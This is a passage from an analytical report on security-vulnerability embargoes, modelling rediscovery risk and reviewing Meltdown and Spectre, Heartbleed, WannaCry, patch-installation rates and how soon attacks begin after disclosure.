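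The studies also count different events. In the RAND data, a rediscovery counts only if it leads to publication, so it is not counted if a government or criminal group finds the same flaw and keeps quiet. In the Harvard data, both finders must report the flaw, and one of them can be Google. If Google's ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher find the same Chrome flaw, that counts as a rediscovery, though neither is a threat to users. Some finders are also not strictly independent, because when a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one component, others start looking there. Herr and colleagues concede that very short gaps between reports may mean that the finders knew of each other's work.

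Neither study directly measures how likely an attacker is to find a reported flaw before the fix is out, which is the question an embargo raises. The Harvard sample is closer, because it consists of reported flaws and covers the time before the fix, but its second finders are people who report what they find. The RAND data start instead from the flaws BUSBY held. Outsiders published 75 of those 207 flaws, more than a third, over 14 years. Those 75 are a tiny share of the flaws that became public in that time (the index Rescorla used added 1,307 in 2002 alone), so BUSBY did not have most reported flaws. But BUSBY is only one group, and nobody has the records of the others.

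In Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentator makes a similar point about governments that stockpile flaws. The VEP is the process by which US agencies decide whether to disclose the flaws they know of. Critics of stockpiling mainly worry that foreign agencies will find the same flaws in secret, but the RAND study measures only how often flaws become public. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge this limit. They wanted data from a second private group but could not get any, and they call their assumption that public finders resemble private ones weak.

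### What an embargo costs in hidden exposure

Even rough rates help to show how much risk an embargo carries. Suppose that on every day of an embargo there is the same small chance, λ, that someone else finds the flaw. The chance that nobody else has found it by day $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. Rescorla used the same formula, written with the average time to discovery, $\theta = 1/\lambda$. The chance that someone has found it is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, and adding this up over an embargo of $T$ days gives the hidden exposure:

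$$H(T) = \int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right) dt = T - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda} \approx \frac{\lambda T^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds when $\lambda T$ is small. Exposure grows with the square of the embargo's length, because a longer embargo gives others more time both to find the flaw and to use it. Halving an embargo therefore cuts the exposure to about a quarter.

At RAND's 5.7% a year, λ is about 0.00016 per day, and a 90-day embargo costs about 0.65 days of hidden exposure. At Android's 20% in 90 days, λ is about 0.0025 and the cost is 9.3 days. The table gives the hidden exposure, in days, for the embargo lengths that the main disclosure policies use:

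| Length of embargo | At 5.7% a year (RAND) | At 9.5% in 90 days (Chrome) | At 20% in 90 days (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 30 days | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 45 days | 0.16 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 0.65 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| 120 days | 1.15 | 7.6 | 16.2 |

These are averages over many flaws. At the Android rate, four out of five embargoes have no exposure, and in the other one a second finder knows of the flaw for about 47 days.

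The alternative to an embargo is to announce the flaw at once and fix it in public, so every attacker knows about it until the fix is ready. If the fix takes $D$ days, secrecy is better as long as $H(T)$ is less than $D$, so the longest embargo worth having is roughly $\sqrt{2D/\lambda}$. For a fix that would take a week in public, that is about 78 days at the Android rate and about 300 at the RAND rate. A project that fixes flaws very quickly gains much less from secrecy. Ozment quotes the developers of the operating system OpenBSD as saying that writing and releasing a proper fix typically took about an hour of work. For them, even a 30-day embargo would be worse than working in the open, because at the Android rate it would mean 1.1 days of exposure.

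Some assumptions in this illustration make secrecy look worse than it is. Like Rescorla's model, it treats every second finder as hostile. If only one in ten were, the 9.3 days would fall to about one. It also counts a day on which one attacker knows of the flaw the same as a day on which all of them do. Finally, it leaves out the time a finder needs to build an attack. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and an attacker who needed that long would have a usable exploit for only about 5.4 of the 90 days on average.

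Other omissions make secrecy look better than it is. The calculation ignores leaks and assumes that secrecy doesn't slow the fix, although fewer people can work on a secret flaw and the vendor feels less pressure to hurry. Both studies miss attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody, so the real λ could be higher than either suggests. Both datasets also predate language models that are good at finding flaws, which have probably raised λ further.

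The constant rate is also a simplification that does not fit the Chrome data. If most rediscoveries come early, the second finder has more of the embargo left in which to attack. Drawing straight lines between the published Chrome figures for one and three months gives about 6 days of exposure over 90 days, instead of 4.3. For Android, the same method gives about 12 days if the 13.9% belongs at one month, but 9.3 if it belongs at 60 days, the same as with a constant rate. The earliest duplicates add the most to these totals, but they are also the most likely to come from people who knew of each other's work.

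## Meltdown and Spectre, a seven-month embargo

In June 2017 Project Zero reported two flaws in the design of processors, the chips that run every program on a computer. The flaws, which became known as Meltdown and Spectre, affected almost every computer made in the previous 20 years. Project Zero set aside its normal 90-day deadline and kept them secret for 216 days. The secrecy ended six days early because outsiders had noticed unexplained changes to Linux. The US Congress then demanded an account from the companies involved, which left an unusually full record of a long embargo.

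### Two flaws in the hardware

To save time, a modern processor uses speculative execution, which means it starts on instructions before it is certain that the program needs them. If the program doesn't need them, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read much faster than main memory.

Suppose a secret byte has the value 83. An attacker gets the processor to read the byte speculatively and then to read entry 83 of a table. The processor discards both results, but entry 83 is now in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries, and the one fast read reveals the secret.

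In Meltdown, the attacker's own program does this to the memory of the kernel, which normally has access to everything on the machine, including other customers' data on a cloud server. *Meltdown* (2018) reports reading other people's data at up to 503 kilobytes per second. In Spectre, the attacker steers a victim's program into speculatively reading its own secrets. According to *Communications of the ACM*, most Intel processors and some Arm designs were open to Meltdown, while Spectre affected processors from virtually every maker.

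No single company could fix Meltdown and Spectre. Each operating system needed its own fix for Meltdown, which hid the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. Spectre also needed new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update. Browser makers had to act because a malicious web page could carry out the attack, and cloud companies had to act because their customers share processors. Intel mainly sells components, so it relied on computer makers to pass on its updates.

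A complete fix requires new chips. Paul Kocher, an independent researcher and one of Spectre's discoverers, estimated in the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre* that manufacturers could keep making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years.

### From June to January

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | Jann Horn of Project Zero discovers both flaws |
| 1 June | Horn reports them to Intel, AMD and Arm; Intel tells Microsoft soon afterwards |
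| By 11 June | Arm tells customers who design their own processors to its specifications |
| 30 August | Project Zero's normal 90 days run out |
| November | The first public hints appear |
| 3 December | Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria finish a working attack and write to Intel |
| 3 January 2018 | Project Zero and the other researchers publish |
| 9 January | Planned publication date |

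The April and June dates for Horn come from Taipei Times (2018), and Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, confirmed to the Senate that Arm learned of the flaws on 1 June. In its reply to a House committee, Intel (2018) said that Google had extended the deadline after consulting the companies that were developing fixes. In its own reply, covered in AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government*, AMD mentioned two extensions, first to 3 January and then to 9 January. The flaws became public on 3 January, before the second extension ended.

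### How outsiders worked it out

Microsoft and Apple could prepare their fixes in private, but Linux developers post every change in public, and the Linux fix for Meltdown was too large to go unnoticed. It was based on KAISER, a defence that the Graz team had proposed earlier in 2017 against a much milder attack. In late 2017 kernel developers began working hard to add it to Linux, and they didn't give the usual reasons for some of the changes.

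The Graz researchers wondered why anyone would go to such trouble over their proposal. They concluded that it must also stop something far worse, and they looked for it. They wrote to Intel on 3 December and waited nine days for an answer, according to Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), which reposts an account from The Verge. Intel then told them that it already knew, and gave them the date they could publish.

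*14th January 2018* (Willison, 2018) quotes another observer who thought the kernel work looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". The chief executive of Atlantic.Net, a smaller cloud provider, told All About Circuits that his company also learned of the problem from the kernel changes. CyberScoop reported that a tweet then drew wider attention, and the companies had to go public.

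The known clues came from public code, not from anyone who broke a promise, although Intel and others called the episode a leak. Stricter confidentiality agreements would therefore not have helped. The same weakness, clues in public code, ended the Dirty Frag embargo within hours in 2026. Thousands of people across the industry were working on Meltdown and Spectre, and Microsoft's Eric Doerr told TechTarget he found it "honestly shocking" that the secret had held for more than six months.

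### Several discoveries in one year

At least four groups independently found one or both flaws. Horn found both. Kocher found Spectre in 2017 and reported it to Intel, Microsoft and others. Michael Schwarz, Daniel Gruss, Moritz Lipp and Stefan Mangard of the Graz team found Meltdown, as did researchers at the German company Cyberus Technology. Another researcher, Anders Fogh, suspected by 2016 that speculative execution might expose kernel memory, but his experiments failed.

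Researchers had discussed the underlying problem as early as 1995, but nobody published a working attack for two decades. In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Fogh compares processor research to mapping unknown territory. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they see much the same frontier and take the same paths across it. He adds that the map is unusually good because almost all of this research is academic.

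The 2017 rediscovery studies would not have predicted that two more teams would find Meltdown before it became public. RAND's figures imply about a 3% chance that anyone else would find a given flaw within 216 days. The chance is 21% at the Chrome rate and 41% at the Android rate. One famous case can't establish a rate, but a constant rate is clearly the wrong model here, because the chance of rediscovery was close to zero for years and then rose sharply once the necessary techniques were familiar. Overlapping discoveries continued after publication. Two teams independently discovered Foreshadow, a related flaw in Intel processors, in January 2018, the month Meltdown came out. Eleven universities and companies share the credit for another group of flaws published in May 2019.

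These discoveries were not fully independent, which weakens the case for long embargoes. The Graz researchers credit their 2016 discussions with Fogh for eventually leading them to Meltdown, and the secret repair work prompted them to look again, so the embargo itself helped cause a rediscovery. Schwarz and his colleagues had a working attack for the last 31 days of secrecy. A hostile group that drew the same conclusion from the same code would have had those days to use it.

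That still doesn't mean the companies should have worked in the open. By the calculation used earlier for shorter embargoes, 216 days of secrecy at the Android rate amounts to about 49 days of hidden exposure. Working in public would have been better only if it had produced the fixes in less than 49 days. This is hard to believe of Spectre, but less so of Meltdown, because, as *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) notes, the main defence already existed as a Linux patch before the announcement. One embargo covered both flaws, so Meltdown, which had the easier fix, had to wait for Spectre.

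### Who heard and who did not

The companies told people roughly in the order they could help. The chip makers came first, then the largest operating system makers. Once fixes were far enough along, Intel told selected computer makers and cloud providers, who had to agree to keep the secret until 9 January. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google knew before the public did. Arm waited until January to tell customers who use its finished designs, because they could take Arm's fix instead of writing their own.

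Smaller firms got less notice. Atlantic.Net's chief executive said that the largest companies had known since about June and most other providers heard only after Christmas, so many were still testing when the news broke. Of the volunteer-run operating systems, FreeBSD's security team heard in late December and OpenBSD's developers learned with the public. Nobody warned hospitals, manufacturers or energy companies, and the House committee asked why, as Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported.

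Intel answered that most industrial control systems were at low risk because they rarely run unfamiliar programs. It also argued that warning their operators would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. This is reasonable as an account of who could write a fix, but it leaves out the operators who had to install one. Manion (2018) pointed out in written testimony that safety-critical systems need long testing before any change, so their operators have the most use for early notice.

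The main political issue was when governments were told. US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, and CERT/CC both learned of the flaws on 3 January. Intel said it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, committee chairman John Thune said that only IBM had contacted the US government beforehand, while some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had known, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). MeriTalk also reported that Arm had told the government beforehand, but Kim wrote in testimony that Arm did so only for a later variant. Senators worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws before the US government did. Nobody produced evidence that China had used them, and Thune conceded that including Huawei was perhaps necessary because its equipment needed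 the fix.

No company accepted responsibility for deciding whether to tell governments. Google left that decision to the chip makers, which it called its standard practice, Global News reported. The chip makers had followed the usual rule of telling only those who could help with a fix. Manion, of CERT/CC, which has coordinated disclosures for 30 years, thought the process had been "tuned too far" towards preventing leaks. CERT/CC normally tells a wider group and accepts the extra risk of leaks. In tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of no leaks by the government's response teams and only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had told.

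He also held that broader cases need shorter embargoes, and arithmetic supports this. If everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance of leaking it each day, the total risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of days. A thousand people over 216 days makes 216,000 person-days. For the secret to have an even chance of lasting that long, each person's daily chance of leaking it would have to be about one in 310,000. For the same total risk, an organiser can tell a few people for a long time or many people for a short time. One compromise is to add people late. A Microsoft programme warns qualified governments five days before publication, but Meltdown and Spectre came out six days early, so that warning would have arrived too late.

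### What the seven months bought

When the news broke, Windows, macOS and Linux had defences against Meltdown, and the largest cloud companies, which run the machines themselves, had protected many of their customers at once. Owners of ordinary computers still had to wait for microcode. Intel said in early January that it expected to have released updates for more than 90% of its recent processors by the end of the following week, according to a copy of its statement in the forum thread *Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities Information*.

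Many of the fixes were bad. Manion's testimony lists several failures:

- Intel's microcode made computers unstable, and later in January Intel asked its customers to stop installing it.
- Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the machine, which was worse than the flaw it fixed.
- Another Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting.
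- Some Lenovo machines running the SUSE version of Linux became unusable.

The fixes also slowed busy servers, and some owners had to buy more machines to make up for it.

Even after seven months, the embargo ended in a rush. Kocher blamed the limited time for testing, while Manion pointed to the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, to the lack of notice. These explanations are compatible, because a small group can write a fix in secret, but testing it on the enormous variety of machines in use takes a large group, most of which heard late or not at all. Thune and his House counterpart made the same point to CERT/CC, warning that late notice to companies that need to test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

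It is harder to judge whether the secrecy prevented attacks. Intel said it had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws before publication. Kim told the Senate that Arm could not detect such an attack, though outside researchers had seen a rise in malicious code only after the announcement. The lack of evidence of earlier attacks is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary software flaw. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" overall, and added that the updates might do little for individual users' security, because the flaws were most dangerous on machines shared by strangers.

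### Long embargoes since then

SecureWorld (2018) quoted Kocher as saying that the embargo process for hardware bugs is "something we don't know how to do". An article on SIGARCH's blog for processor designers argued that nobody should publish such flaws until someone uses them in a real attack. This approach depends on noticing the attack, which Arm could not have done, and on nobody else finding the flaw, which would have been a risky assumption in 2017.

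In practice, companies kept the long embargo and gave better advance notice. Before another Spectre variant became public in May 2018, Arm gave affected customers about a month's notice and briefed the US government. Silvanovich now urges vendors to plan for sudden publication, including ways to protect users without a patch.

The embargo on Downfall, a flaw that let one user of an Intel processor read another's data, lasted even longer. Daniel Moghimi reported the flaw in August 2022 and published it in August 2023, and it stayed secret for almost a year. Downfall affected only Intel's chips, and Intel could write the main fix alone, as microcode that outsiders cannot easily read. The Meltdown embargo required rival companies to cooperate, and part of the work was publicly visible. This suggests that the number of parties and the visibility of the fix matter more than the embargo's length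 in keeping a secret. Length still matters, because at the same rate of rediscovery a year-long embargo creates roughly two and a half times as much hidden exposure as the 2017 one.

Hardware repairs also continue long after any embargo. In 2025 researchers stole a web server's private key from another customer's virtual machine in a commercial cloud, despite the defences in place. Google paid them $151,515, its cloud division's largest reward at the time, according to the programme of the Dutch hacker camp WHY2025 (2025). Google and Amazon published their responses on the day of the researchers' talk.

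## Heartbleed and WannaCry, and how fast patches are installed

A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, so an embargo achieves little if people install the patch slowly. In April 2014, the operators of the most popular websites fixed a flaw called Heartbleed within two days of hearing about it. But in 2017, Windows users had 59 days to install the patch that would have stopped the WannaCry attack, and the attack still held computers for ransom in hospitals, government offices and businesses around the world.

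### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library. Two computers with an encrypted connection can send each other "heartbeat" messages to check that both are still there. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity. The fix was a simple check on the length.

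Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. The next day the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which told OpenSSL on 7 April. Once the developers knew that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to publish, and they released the fix that day. By then Google had known about the flaw for 17 days and Codenomicon for five.

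CloudFlare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many other websites, heard about Heartbleed privately and patched early. Red Hat, Debian and a few other distributors had less than 24 hours' notice, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned with the public. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) blame this hasty and poorly coordinated disclosure for delaying patches.

The researchers began scanning the internet two days after Heartbleed was made public, so they had to estimate how many websites had been vulnerable at the start. Among the million most popular sites, 60% of those with encryption supported heartbeats, and 91% of these ran server software known to be affected, which gives an upper limit of 55% of the sites with encryption. For the lower limit of 24%, they counted only sites with newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had introduced in the same version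 as heartbeats.

| Time since publication | Vulnerable share of popular encrypted sites | Vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers |
|---|---|---|
| At publication | 24–55% | not known |
| 2 days | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| 58 days | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Operators fixed between half and four fifths of the vulnerable popular sites in two days. Patching slowed sharply after about two weeks. The scanner recorded some timed-out tests as safe, so the later figures slightly undercount vulnerable sites. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports a separate scan of the whole internet, which found 1.76 million vulnerable servers on 10 April and 1.47 million three days later.

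Ten networks, mostly belonging to hosting companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. When several of them patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share of all encrypted web servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

Three weeks after Heartbleed was made public, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether warning network operators directly would lead more of them to patch. They left out devices such as printers and firewalls, which many owners had no way to patch, and looked up the operators responsible for about 213,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They divided the 4,648 contacts at random into two groups and emailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one of their servers, 47% more than the 26.8% in the second group, which had not yet been emailed. The second group caught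 up after its own warning, and both levelled off at about 57%.

Most of the operators probably knew about Heartbleed already, since all 17 who answered a short survey knew about it and had tried to fix it. The most common reasons some servers were still vulnerable were that the operators didn't control them directly or had missed them in their own scans.

Installing the patch also didn't stop an attacker from using a private key already copied from a site, so owners needed to replace the key and the certificate that authenticates it. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable two days after publication, 73% had a patch within a month, but only 10% had a new certificate, and 14% of the sites with new certificates had kept the old key. Dumitraș (2014) reports that more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had still not been reissued three weeks after publication.

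Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before publication, although the records covered only part of the two years the flaw had existed. The first attempt came 21 and a half hours after publication. By then, all but five of the 100 most popular sites had a fix. Giving distributors a month to prepare in secret would have helped the smaller sites most. But two finders had discovered the flaw independently within 12 days, so OpenSSL couldn't count on it staying secret for a month.

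### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. It spread using EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, according to Rapid7's *Wanna Decryptor WNCRY Ransomware Explained* (2017). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and WannaCry started spreading on 12 May. Users therefore had 31 days to install the patch before the exploit became public, and another 28 days before the worm started spreading.

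Within a week of the leak, before WannaCry appeared, other attackers had put DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same collection, on thousands of Windows machines, according to The Register's *Script kiddies pwn 1000s of Windows boxes using leaked NSA hack tools* (2017). They needed little skill because the NSA had already built the tools.

Nobody counted the unpatched machines on each of these dates, but scans give rough limits for those that attackers could reach directly from the internet. Rapid7's chief data scientist, quoted in Dark Reading's *1 Million Endpoints Exposed on Public Internet via Microsoft File-Sharing Services*, said the company had found about 800,000 Windows systems exposing file sharing, "a good chunk" of them open to WannaCry. Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* gives minimum figures. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, initially found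 about 100,000 machines with DoublePulsar, which attackers could normally install only where the patch was missing. A month after WannaCry, it still found 91,081 machines with the flaw.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Unpatched Windows machines reachable from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | Up to about 800,000 |
| 14 April | The exploit leaks | Roughly 100,000 to 800,000 in the following weeks |
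| 12 May | WannaCry spreads | Probably at least 91,000 |
| Mid-June | Shodan's count | 91,081 |

Much higher numbers circulated at the time. Threatpost's *NSA's DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* quoted Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group as saying that 62,000 to 65,000 infected machines were about 3.1% of the vulnerable ones, which implies about 2 million vulnerable machines. That is close to the 2.3 million machines of all kinds that Shodan found offering file sharing, so Tentler's total may have included patched ones.

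All these figures leave out machines behind company firewalls, which may have mattered more. Rapid7 (2017) explained that the worm spread to unpatched devices connected directly to the internet, and then to those on the same internal network. One unpatched machine could therefore expose hundreds of others that internet scans would have missed.

Two years after the WannaCry outbreak, Rapid7 (2019) estimated that 500,000 to 1 million machines still exposed SMB, the file-sharing system that EternalBlue attacks, to the internet. Not all of them were vulnerable, and many internet providers had blocked outside access to SMB, which hides unpatched machines without fixing them. Attempts to use EternalBlue had become routine. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm ESET's detections of these attempts dropped to a few hundred a day after WannaCry, then rose from September 2017 and passed the 2017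 peaks in April 2018, 13 months after the patch.

### Eight million Windows computers

The publicity around Heartbleed and WannaCry must have made people patch faster. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) gives a better picture of ordinary patching. It uses five years of data from 8.4 million computers running Symantec's security software to track 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, including browsers, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word. For each update, the paper estimates the share of vulnerable computers that still lacked it on each day.

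The median update took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, but this figure seems to cover only the 78% of updates that reached that point before the data ended. Of all updates, 29% reached half of the computers within 30 days and 54% within 100 days, so a typical update probably took two to three months to do so.

The differences between programs were large:

| Program | Median days until half had the fix | How it updated |
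|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | Automatically throughout |
| Firefox | 36 | Mostly manual, automatic later |
| Word | 79 | Through Microsoft's update service |
| Safari | 123 | By prompting the user |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | Mostly manual, automatic later |
| Flash Player | 247 | Mostly manual, automatic later |

Across all ten programs, versions that updated silently reached half of the computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for versions that needed the user to act. Part of this gap may come from which programs switched to silent updates, but silent updates were also faster within Reader, Flash and Firefox, the three programs for which the study gives separate figures. The kind of user mattered too, and updates reached half of the computers that had security analysis tools installed in 18 days.

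Even Chrome needed 246 days to reach 90%. An earlier study had found that 97% of Chrome copies were up to date within 21 days, but it counted only copies in active use. Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed and forgotten. Forgotten copies are still dangerous, and the researchers demonstrated two ways to make a computer open one instead of the patched program.

They then compared patching with the date of the first recorded exploit, for the 54 flaws where that date was known. The median exploit appeared 19 days after disclosure, when at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the fix. The 14% is an upper limit because some exploits were probably in use before anyone recorded them.

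Their data also contain an early version of the problem Silvanovich now describes, in which a patch reveals the flaw. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and as many as 118. An attacker who studied the first patch could attack users of the other program before they had a patch to install.

### Patching in 2025

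These figures are more than a decade old, and automatic updates are now much more common. But businesses often turn them off to test each update first, and recent figures for businesses are not encouraging. Verizon's annual data breach report, published in May 2026, covers more than 13,000 organisations in the year to October 2025. It looks at flaws in a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists a flaw once there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it. These are the flaws organisations have most reason to fix.

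According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities it covers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Exploited flaws became the most common way into a victim's network, accounting for 31% of breaches where the route was known, up from 20%.

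Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 catalogue flaws to fix, up from 11. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* says most of the data predate the surge in flaws found with AI, so the surge can't explain the slowdown, though it will probably add to the workload.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with some of the data, which it counts in instances, meaning one flaw on one machine. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and that about 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. IT Voice's summary of the full Qualys study puts the share still open after seven days at 63%.

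Qualys sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in showing that manual patching has failed. But judging by its own numbers, people seem to have been working harder. Instances grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years, and organisations closed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year. The 2025 figures also only returned to the level of 2023, after two years of improvement.

Abbasi puts the median time from detection to repair at nine days, far below Verizon's 43. The nine days probably describe individual machines, while the 43 days end only when an organisation has repaired every affected machine. An attacker usually needs only one unrepaired machine, so Verizon's figure may be more useful for judging whether an organisation is safe.

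### How soon attacks begin

The patch gap matters less if attackers take months to exploit a flaw, but the published figures for how long they take seem to conflict. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues collected the most complete recent evidence to test whether AI had changed how flaws are found, fixed and attacked. AI agents gathered more than 50,000 sources on what AI systems had done in real software, and two of the researchers reviewed the 128 dated steps drawn from them. The team also compared seven common predictions with a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 entries in the CVE list (the standard public register of flaws) and a sample of 1,417 of ZDI's 14,738 published advisories.

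The CVE list gained 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the 39,638 of the same months a year earlier, and a larger share of them were rated critical or high severity. Vendors still took about as long to fix a reported flaw, and ZDI's yearly median stayed in the range of 96 to 119 days given earlier. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest so far, but it covers only 28 fixed cases from six weeks. ZDI's sample also excludes any advisory that credits an AI system, and ZDI presses vendors to meet a deadline. Vendors that receive many reports at once from AI developers have fixed a much smaller share of the reported flaws.

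The time to attack didn't change either. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median listing came two to five days after the record in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend.

The security firm Mandiant has published a much more dramatic series, which Lbath and colleagues quote. In 2018 and 2019, the first attack Mandiant saw came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average was 5 days, and the estimate for 2025 is −7, meaning that the first attack came an average of 7 days before the patch.

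Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Mandiant reports a mean, counted from the patch. Lbath and colleagues report a median, counted from the CVE record, and leave out flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days later. They stop counting at CISA's listing, which can come well after the first attack, so an attack that began weeks before anyone published the flaw will usually appear as a gap of about zero.

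Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Mandiant saw attacks on five flaws in each period:

| Period | Days from patch to first attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 2, 3, 10, 300 | 63 | 3 |
| Late | −50, 2, 3, 4, 6 | −7 | 3 |

The mean falls by 70 days because one very late attack disappears and one very early attack takes its place, while the median stays at three days. The real data may look different, but the mean can fall a lot without the typical attack getting faster. A large fall may reflect fewer attacks on old flaws and more on zero-days. AI also can't explain most of Mandiant's fall, because the drop from 63 days to 5 came before language models were finding flaws in real software.

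A negative time to attack means attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out, so a longer embargo would not have protected anyone from them. The median of two to five days is a better guide to what happens after a patch, and it leaves users very little time to install one. But it covers only flaws that attackers used, and they never use most flaws.

Demonstrations suggest that the time between a patch and an exploit could become even shorter. Lbath and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners, wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, produced attacks on six releases of Firefox using only information that was public on the day of each release. The researchers can't tell from the records whether defenders have kept up so far or attackers haven't used such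 models at scale.

### What 7, 30 or 90 quiet days are worth

Whether a quiet period after the patch helps users, like the 30 days in Project Zero's 90+30 rule, depends on how fast they install it and whether attackers can work out the flaw from it. The Qualys figures for 2025 can serve as an example. Set aside the 9% of machines that nobody seems likely to repair. The share of all machines that were open and would eventually get the fix then fell from 54% at day 7 to 26% at day 28, so it halved about every 20 days. If patching had followed the same pattern from the day the patch came out, the share of machines still open after $t$ days would be

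$$U(t) = 0.09 + 0.91 \times 2^{-t/20}$$

This matches both Qualys figures if CISA listed each flaw about eight days after the patch. Half of the machines have the fix after 23 days, which is slower than for Heartbleed and faster than for the typical program in Nappa and colleagues' data.

The table shows the share of machines still vulnerable when attackers first know enough to attack. In the second column, attackers learn nothing until the details are published. In the third, they can work out the flaw from the patch, but this takes them 19 days, the median delay before an exploit appeared in the older data. In the last, it takes them only hours.

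| Days of secrecy after the patch | Patch reveals nothing | Attackers need 19 days | Attackers need hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | about 100% |
| 7 | 80% | 80% | about 100% |
| 30 | 41% | 56% | about 100% |
| 90 | 13% | 56% | about 100% |

If a vulnerability's details stay secret after the patch is released, a week of secrecy gives a fifth of machines time to install it, 30 days covers 59%, and 90 days covers 87%. Each extra day protects fewer machines, and the last 60 days add only 28 percentage points. Secrecy stops helping once attackers have worked out the flaw from the patch, whether that takes them 19 days or a few hours.

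Even the second column is probably too optimistic, because the curve comes from flaws that CISA had publicly listed as under attack, and people patch faster when they know they are in danger. After a 2002 OpenSSL flaw, Rescorla saw one wave of patching after the announcement and another after a worm exploited it. Nappa and colleagues found that patching of a 2011 Flash flaw picked up again ten days after a surge in attacks. Users who get a patch with no explanation may put off installing it. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 45 days, and none stayed unpatched permanently, 30 quiet days would protect only 37% of them.

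WannaCry fits this pattern, though nobody has the data to test it properly. On the curve, 40% of machines would still have been unpatched after 31 days, when the exploit leaked, and 21% after 59 days, when the worm appeared. A worm can do enormous damage when a fifth of machines are unpatched, especially if it needs only one of them to get into a company.

Installing patches faster still helps when the patch reveals the flaw to attackers. On the same curve, if attacks can begin on the first day, the average machine is exposed for 33 of the first 90 days. If the share of vulnerable machines halved every 10 days instead of every 20, that would fall to 21 days.

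Time before a patch is released can also help some users directly. During the Heartbleed embargo, Google, CloudFlare and Akamai protected their own servers before attackers had a patch to study. A few extra days would have let Ubuntu and Cisco prepare fixes for release on the same day as OpenSSL's. Ordinary users benefit only indirectly, and each extra day leaves them exposed to a flaw they don't know about. A second team had already found the Heartbleed flaw.

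## Dirty Frag, a five-day embargo that ended within hours

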